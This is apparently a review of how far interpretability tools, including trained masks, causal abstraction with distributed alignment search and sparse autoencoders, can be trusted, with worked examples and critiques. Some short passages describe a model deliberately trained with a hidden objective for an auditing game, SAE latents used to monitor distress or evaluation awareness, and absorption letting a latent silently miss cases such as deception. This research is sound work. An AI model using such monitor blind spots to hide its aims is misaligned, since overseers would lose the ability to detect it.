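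In the logarithmic version, one random network can, with high probability, approximate every network of a fixed architecture, using a different mask for each, so the information about the task must be in the mask. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to attention layers and to transformers without normalisation.

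These results refute the argument that a mask must reveal an existing ability because it adds no weights. But they concern large networks and masks that keep many weights, so they don't imply that 50 edges of a GPT-2 with random weights could identify indirect objects, or that gradient descent would find those edges if they could.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Small circuits are safer in this respect and easier to read. To get them, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network before training any masks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, down to about one nonzero weight in 1,000, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

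The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and trained a mask of on/off switches for each task. Each switch controlled one node, meaning a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. The switches used a strict on/off step when the network ran and a smooth substitute when gradients were calculated. The nodes left on formed the circuit, and the rest stayed at their average activation. At equal loss on the original training data, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models.

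One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full:

1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the signal for any quotation mark to find the opening one, and copies the signal for its kind to the end of the string. This determines the closing mark.

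In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages its signal over the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. To get this circuit, the researchers used the mask but also removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted.

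The bracket circuit led to a prediction about the whole model. If the model averages over the text, a longer list should dilute the signal and make it close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake. That's better evidence than the circuit's own score, which doesn't directly measure the parts that the mask switched off. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method, or long lists may be hard for other reasons.

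Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse ablation, removing only the nodes in each circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed. The model therefore depends on these nodes, but the test doesn't show that they do the same thing in the full model as in the circuit. They acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the full standard of causal scrubbing. Swapping activations that supposedly had the same meaning was harmless for only some tasks. In early tests, it was also much harder for a circuit to keep working when irrelevant nodes were replaced with values from other inputs rather than with averages.

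A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable (2026)*, examines when individual weights matter across all the training data, without using task masks. A language model wrote a short account of each weight, and the researchers checked it on new text. They counted 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models as interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. This result supports sparse training but does not validate the masks.

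### Found or made

The masks did less well in a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026). Drori trained small sparse models on children's-style stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then trained a mask to select nodes that would complete "when leo went to the woods," with "is", but complete the same sentence about Rita with "when". No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet the mask found about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

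This control is the counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The trained model did distinguish male from female names, and the mask connected that distinction to arbitrary words. A mask can therefore build a new circuit from parts that the network learned for other purposes. Running the same mask training on random weights would miss this, because it would show only how much a mask can do without such parts.

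Random masks of equal size are a weaker control. If they fail where the learned mask succeeds, the choice of nodes matters, but Zhou and colleagues saw the same difference in untrained networks.

Testing masks on a changed task can expose failures that more examples of the original task would not. Drori trained masks on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both people in a new sentence had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 masks trained with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on the new sentences.

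Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit. In another circuit, an attention head that had attended to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still worked because the remaining channels were almost inactive except at names. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned model would be correct for that model but wrong for the original.

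These failures do not directly apply to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, though choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 more nodes. Normalisation, the step that rescales activations, may cause part of the problem, because it can amplify the little signal that remains after pruning. Fixing the scale at its original value made circuits much larger. It improved performance on the same-gender sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

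A reader of Drori's post proposed a harder test. When all the unselected nodes are removed at once, training can find a mask for which the effects of the removals happen to cancel out. In the proposed test, an adversary would try to make the circuit fail by choosing which unselected nodes to remove and which to leave running. The adversary would have to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

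## Learned maps between a network and a hypothesised algorithm

A trained mask picks out a set of parts, but someone still has to work out what those parts compute. Researchers can also write down an algorithm first and then use gradient descent to search the network's activations for the algorithm's variables, which makes the explanation partly hand-written and partly learned. Méloux and colleagues call this order "what-then-where".

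### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this method is causal abstraction, which defines when a complicated system implements a simpler one. It represents both the algorithm and the network as diagrams of variables, each of which depends on earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change in the network.

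The change is usually an activation patch, which researchers in this area call an interchange intervention. It copies the value of one variable from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This measure is stricter than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs, because the network must also give the right answer for combinations of values that no single input produces.

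Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks whether both are 1. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Copying the first variable from the source gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs "true". Copying h₁ from the source changes the network's sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm therefore fails the test if h₁ is taken to represent the first variable, even though the network is always right on ordinary inputs.

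The problem is the choice of coordinates. The network's first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes x₁ and x₂. Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. If the experimenter copies the first of these and converts the result back to neuron values, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". In these coordinates the algorithm passes every test.

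### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations by gradient descent:

1. A person writes the algorithm, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. For a random base and source, the algorithm runs with one variable copied from the source. Its output is the target.
3. The network runs on both inputs. A rotation matrix R converts the two activations to new coordinates, the chosen coordinates are copied from the source to the base, and the inverse of R converts the result back.
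4. The rest of the network runs on the altered activation. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the target.
5. After many repetitions, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

Coordinates that are not assigned to any variable hold everything the algorithm leaves out. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a separate part of the activation for functionally irrelevant activity. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a later version of the method, in which a learned mask sets the number of coordinates for each variable.

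If a variable gets only one coordinate, the patch is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v,

where v is a direction of length 1. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, choosing v means setting 767 independent numbers, so the search has a good deal of freedom even for a single yes-or-no variable.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and classifies whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or different in both. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for equality, then compares the results. They found a rotation with 100% accuracy for this algorithm. They also reached 100% on a language model trained to predict whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". The hypothesised variable in that case was whether the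 first word implies the second.

The two perfect scores meant different things, but it took a further analysis to discover this. The supposed implication variable could be split into a representation of each word, so the network had only stored the two words side by side, while the equality variables could not be split this way. A perfect score also does not single out one algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for two rival algorithms in the same XOR network.

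### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can have the expected effect through a route the network doesn't normally use. For a patch to work, the patched direction must distinguish the source from the base, and changing the activation along it must affect the output. A learned direction can combine two unrelated directions that each supply one of these properties.

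Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, because its weight is 0. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

Now patch from input a into input b along (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length 1. The formula above adds (a − b)/2 to each of the first two coordinates, which gives

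((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2, b).

The output is 2 × (a − b)/2 + b = a. With a = 5 and b = 1, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Patching the third coordinate also gives 5. Both directions therefore get the same score, although patching along (1, 1, 0) takes information from a coordinate that the output ignores and changes the output through one that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, some heads pass on which of the two names came first, and later heads use this to choose a name. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction carrying this information, first in an MLP layer between the two groups of heads and then in the residual stream. They patched from sentences with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name.

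| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

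The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. The learned direction depends on these dimensions for most of its effect. If the layer carried the information, patching all of it should have at least as much effect as patching the direction, but it slightly helped the model instead. The direction still worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so it wasn't merely overfitted. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

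The direction in the residual stream held up much better. It also resembled a direction the researchers had separately calculated, the one to which the name mover heads' attention is most sensitive. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a position has to pass, and checking more than the final output.

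The same pattern appears for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching a learned direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was removed. This helps explain an earlier finding about ROME, a method that inserts a false fact by making a small change to one layer's weights. Its edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In a range of layers, the edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction that relies on ignored dimensions, so its success doesn't show where the fact is stored.

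### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs make activations vary in many directions, and that there is no reason why later layers should use all of that variation. A faithful representation can therefore also include a part that later layers ignore.

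Their counterexample is the third coordinate of the copying network, which both sides accept as the right answer. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights ignore, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output. Patching from 5 into 1 with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect, so the right direction seems to fail Makelov and colleagues' test. But this happens only because the second part is shorter than length 1, and rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect. The corresponding part of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also has the full effect when rescaled, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The table shows that it can distinguish right from misleading directions in GPT-2.

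Makelov and colleagues concede that their toy example depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. They also accept that the MLP layer in GPT-2 could contain two representations of name order that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, arguing that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components should contain a misleading direction. Their best evidence is the result with random weights, a form of the random-network control.

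Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is more convincing. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and cite accuracies of about 85% for distributed alignment search on the language model Alpaca. The reduction in logit difference can look large when hardly anything has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components of GPT-2 contribute to choosing the name, and that three with such an effect would be enough to change the answer. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction matches only a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and would probably fail on other facts.

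Neither of the real cases therefore combines a misleading direction with high interchange accuracy on new examples. Later work supplied stronger cases.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a variable stored along a curve would need a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

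- One could number all the possible inputs, as one could for texts or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

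These assumptions are fairly weak for a language model. Sutter and colleagues proved that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The proof works because an activation identifies the input that produced it. The map can therefore convert each activation into coordinates that each identify the input, and so determine every variable of the algorithm. After a swap, some coordinates identify the source and the rest identify the base, which is enough to determine the algorithm's answer. The network never produces such a mixture by itself, so the map can act as a lookup table, converting the mixture back into any activation that leads to the required answer. In the earlier example with two inputs, the map would receive one coordinate from (1, 1) and another from (0, 1), and return some activation for which the network outputs "true".

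The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find this map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this using invertible neural networks as maps. On the task with four objects, these maps reached more than 80% accuracy even when the network under study was untrained. When the maps were rotations, accuracy on the trained network fell in the third layer, as if the variables were harder to find there. The drop disappeared with the more flexible invertible networks. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, training failed to find an accurate map of any kind. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which the researchers attribute to the maps being too small.

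They then studied the indirect-object task in language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order. In randomly initialised models of every size, the flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy, even though these models can't do the task at all.

High accuracy with a flexible map is weak evidence that a model has learned the task, but the complexity needed to reach that accuracy may be more informative. The largest of these models began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. A rotation came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

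Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma" in choosing which maps to allow. Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that the network doesn't use.

### Ways to restrict the map

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variables linearly. Their Pythia results make this attractive, but they admit they can't justify the intuition formally. Even rotations, which are linear, sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may be able to learn part of the task. Some networks also store information non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can use an activation's direction for a symbol and its size for the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction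 Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. A variable that seems to be stored non-linearly may also be the wrong one to look for, as with the colours of the discs in Othello-GPT.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose this neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and a second coordinate, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along the direction (1, 1) gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so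 the model switches from "is" to "are". The experiment wrongly suggests that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

This differs from the case in GPT-2's MLP layer because the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, and because the patch joins two unrelated concepts. Real models don't have this added neuron, but they often have directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

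Another proposal is to penalise a map for its complexity. This reopens the unsettled question of how powerful a probe should be. Researchers could use control tasks and description length here too, and could also report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy on the trained network and on a randomly initialised copy. That comparison would have exposed the problem with the 100% scores on untrained Pythia models. It would help much less with parasite features, because their maps are already simple.

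Requiring the map to work on new kinds of input also rules out only some misleading maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low, so the perfect scores had depended on familiar names. But the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer kept its effect on new names and templates, and a parasite feature that joins a general direction for gender to a general direction for number should also work on new sentences.

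Other experiments can detect these cases. Makelov and colleagues patched whole components, removed the parts of a direction that later layers ignore, and checked which heads write to it. The heads that write to the direction in the residual stream included the S-inhibition heads, as the hand-written circuit predicts. These checks were possible because other researchers had already described the circuit by hand. High interchange accuracy is much harder to interpret for a behaviour that nobody has studied in this way.

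### The philosophical defence

Philosophers had a similar dispute about minds and computers. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle made what are called triviality arguments: if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard causal abstraction as a precise version of that reply. They regard the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument against it.

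They accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They start from the view that explaining a system means knowing what would happen if one changed it. Any alignment map, however contorted, gives this knowledge because it specifies how to alter the network to get each result the algorithm predicts. It also lets someone change one variable while leaving the others alone. They therefore keep a minimal notion of implementation that allows any map, and add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little.

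Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation also has to predict what the system will do in new situations, including after further training. If a child uses the algorithm for four objects to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A child who failed with arrows would not have learned the general algorithm. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help to predict how a language model will handle variations of a task, such as a change of currency in a question about prices. They expect such predictions to work only when the map follows how the network encodes information, and they think the right restrictions on the map may differ between systems and tasks.

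The defence succeeds as an account of the word "implements", but it removes much of the reason to think high interchange accuracy is important. Under the minimal notion, a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't help predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and people usually want an explanation to make such predictions.

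## Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild a network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, then label the dictionary's entries, called latents. SAEs don't require a hypothesis or labelled examples, whereas an alignment map can only find a variable that somebody has already thought of.

### Architecture and training

An SAE has one wide hidden layer. Given an activation x, usually from the residual stream, it computes

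z = ReLU(Ex + b), and x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder E determines how active each latent is, and z lists the results. The decoder D has one column for each latent, which is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training originally minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets its strength. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

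The penalty also makes latents too weak. If an activation consists of a single feature with strength 1, a latent with value z gives a loss of (1 − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Newer designs limit the number of active latents instead. TopK SAEs keep the k most active latents for each activation, and BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k across a batch. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, and even the smallest has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

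If the superposition hypothesis is right, the sparsest accurate reconstruction should use the network's own features. This is an assumption, because the loss does not measure what later layers do with the activation. An SAE also has many free parameters. A typical one for the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, has 73,728 latents, so its decoder alone has about 170 million parameters.

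### Early results and uses

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that the first SAEs, trained on small transformers, had latents that responded to DNA sequences or legal terms. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In a 2025 exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the initial hopes were to find concepts nobody had anticipated, to represent them crisply, and ideally to break activations down completely.

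SAEs have done best at the first of these. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used one to inspect a dataset of harmful and harmless requests. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless requests turned out to include questions. In an auditing game at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. SAEs were among the tools that helped. Anthropic also uses SAEs to investigate conversations in which a model behaves worryingly. Researchers look for active latents related to, for example, distress or the model's awareness that it is being evaluated, and may then use those latents to monitor other conversations (Der, Kamath and Thompson, *Circuits Updates*, 2026).

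In the first two cases, people only needed the latent to give them an idea they could check by other means, such as whether the harmless requests contained questions. People can also get such ideas from simpler tools. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in the auditing game, and other researchers have found faults in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

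### Sparse autoencoders for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One had the weights from before training. The other two had random numbers with the same mean and variance in place of the trained weights, but one of them kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random embedding every time it occurred, which destroys the connection between activations and text.

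A language model labelled 100 latents per SAE, then used the labels to judge which tokens would activate the latents. In the largest model, the label scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control with changing embeddings scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. The gap in label scores was larger in small models, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers.

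Since a random network preserves some of the structure of its input text, a latent that responds to one rare word can have an accurate label even in a random network. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Some latents in trained networks therefore seem to reflect learned computation, even though the label scores did not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

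### Known features and frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance. The features could therefore be learned from the data, but good reconstruction did not show whether an SAE had learned them.

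Real features, unlike these, are not independent of one another. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with correlated and hierarchical features and found the same disconnect between reconstruction and latent quality. They consider such tests a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by design is unlikely to work on a real model.

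For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that stay partly random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and fixed, and training only changes when each latent is active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that each latent responds to is random and fixed. Training changes only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.

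The best frozen versions came close to the trained SAEs. On how well labels predicted when a latent would be active, they scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. On sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a single latent, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. The causal editing test swaps latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. There the frozen versions scored 0.73 against 0.72. TopK's advantage on artificial data disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions were also competitive.

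These scores do not all come from the same frozen version, as the results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B show.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score is the average of two parts, changing the target fact and preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is hardly better. The soft-frozen decoder did well on this test, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum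 similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell to 0.68. Across two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the frozen versions "match" trained ones, but the differences are small for scores that many researchers had taken as evidence that SAEs find a model's real features.

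The benchmarks may be at fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard set of tests repeatedly on the same SAE. Two single runs of the sparse probing test had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. At some settings, two other tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. The most reliable test used probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but it still separated variants of the same design poorly. Tests this noisy also can't establish that trained and frozen SAEs are equally good.

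*SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAEs to audit predictions about clinical trials. Its latents scored higher than a random dictionary on every reported measure. But the random dictionary was entirely untrained, and about half its entries were active on every token, so it was easier to beat than a frozen SAE.

### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty can favour a wrong dictionary even when the right one would reconstruct the activations perfectly. The milder effect is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one latent into several. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those with a capital "L". Both are easy to understand, but the number of latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't show how many concepts the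 network has.

Absorption is more serious. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction w, both of length 1. Its activation on "short" is then s + w. Two dictionaries can reconstruct this exactly:

1. The first has the latents s and w. Both are active with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ.
2. The second has s and the combined direction (s + w)/√2. Only the combined latent is active, with strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

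Training favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another. In a test with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all of them when they were independent, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped activating on inputs that contained both.

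The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085 has only about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but it is about five times as active, so it adds roughly as much of that direction. Ablating latent 1085 strongly reduced the model's tendency to name "S" as the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

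Someone who labelled latent 6510 from the tokens that activate it most would call it "starts with S" and have no warning that it misses "short", which a linear probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption would matter most if somebody relied on a latent to detect every case of something dangerous, such as deception.

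### Different dictionaries from different starts

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many latents reappeared in almost all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

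Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many unstable latents responded to spelling, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. As a group, though, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace in each SAE. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, in which case the plane may be real even if neither pair is special.

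Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often, and after brief further training these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Stability is useful, but it doesn't prove that a latent is right, because absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so an absorbed latent could reappear every time. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with similar performance don't necessarily have similar latents. In one of its comparisons, an SAE trained with a hundredth of the full budget preserved the language model's performance almost as well as one trained with all of it, scoring 0.948 against 0.958.

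### Latents that seemed unique to chat models

The sparsity penalty misled researchers who used crosscoders to compare models. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. The models share latents, but each latent has a separate direction for each model. Researchers classified a latent as "chat-only" if its direction in the base model had shrunk to zero, and earlier work suggested that such latents were concepts learned in chat training.

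Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can produce chat-only latents for concepts that both models have. For a latent with activation z, the penalty is proportional to z times the combined length of its two directions. This causes two problems:

- If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there all the way to zero, although keeping it would improve the reconstruction.
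- The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent for both models or with a separate latent for each. If every direction has length 1, the first option costs z × (1 + 1) and the second costs z × 1 + z × 1, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared latent.

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each chat-only latent to add to best explain the base model's activations, then divided this by the same figure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They applied versions of this test to 3,176 chat-only latents from a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and found that most were not specific to the chat model.

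A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems, because it doesn't penalise the length of directions and a duplicate latent takes up one of the limited number of places for active latents. Minder and colleagues checked this by adding latents to the base model's activations and running the chat model's remaining layers on the result. At the start of a response, the half of the latents ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking failed to identify the important latents.

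The better crosscoder had latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several reasons to refuse a request. But it can't show whether chat training created a concept or only changed when the model uses an existing one.

### Comparisons with simple probes

SAEs could be useful even if their latents are not the network's own features. Smith and colleagues tested this on the chat model Gemma 2 9B by trying to detect whether a user wants something harmful. Some training prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks, along with harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters.

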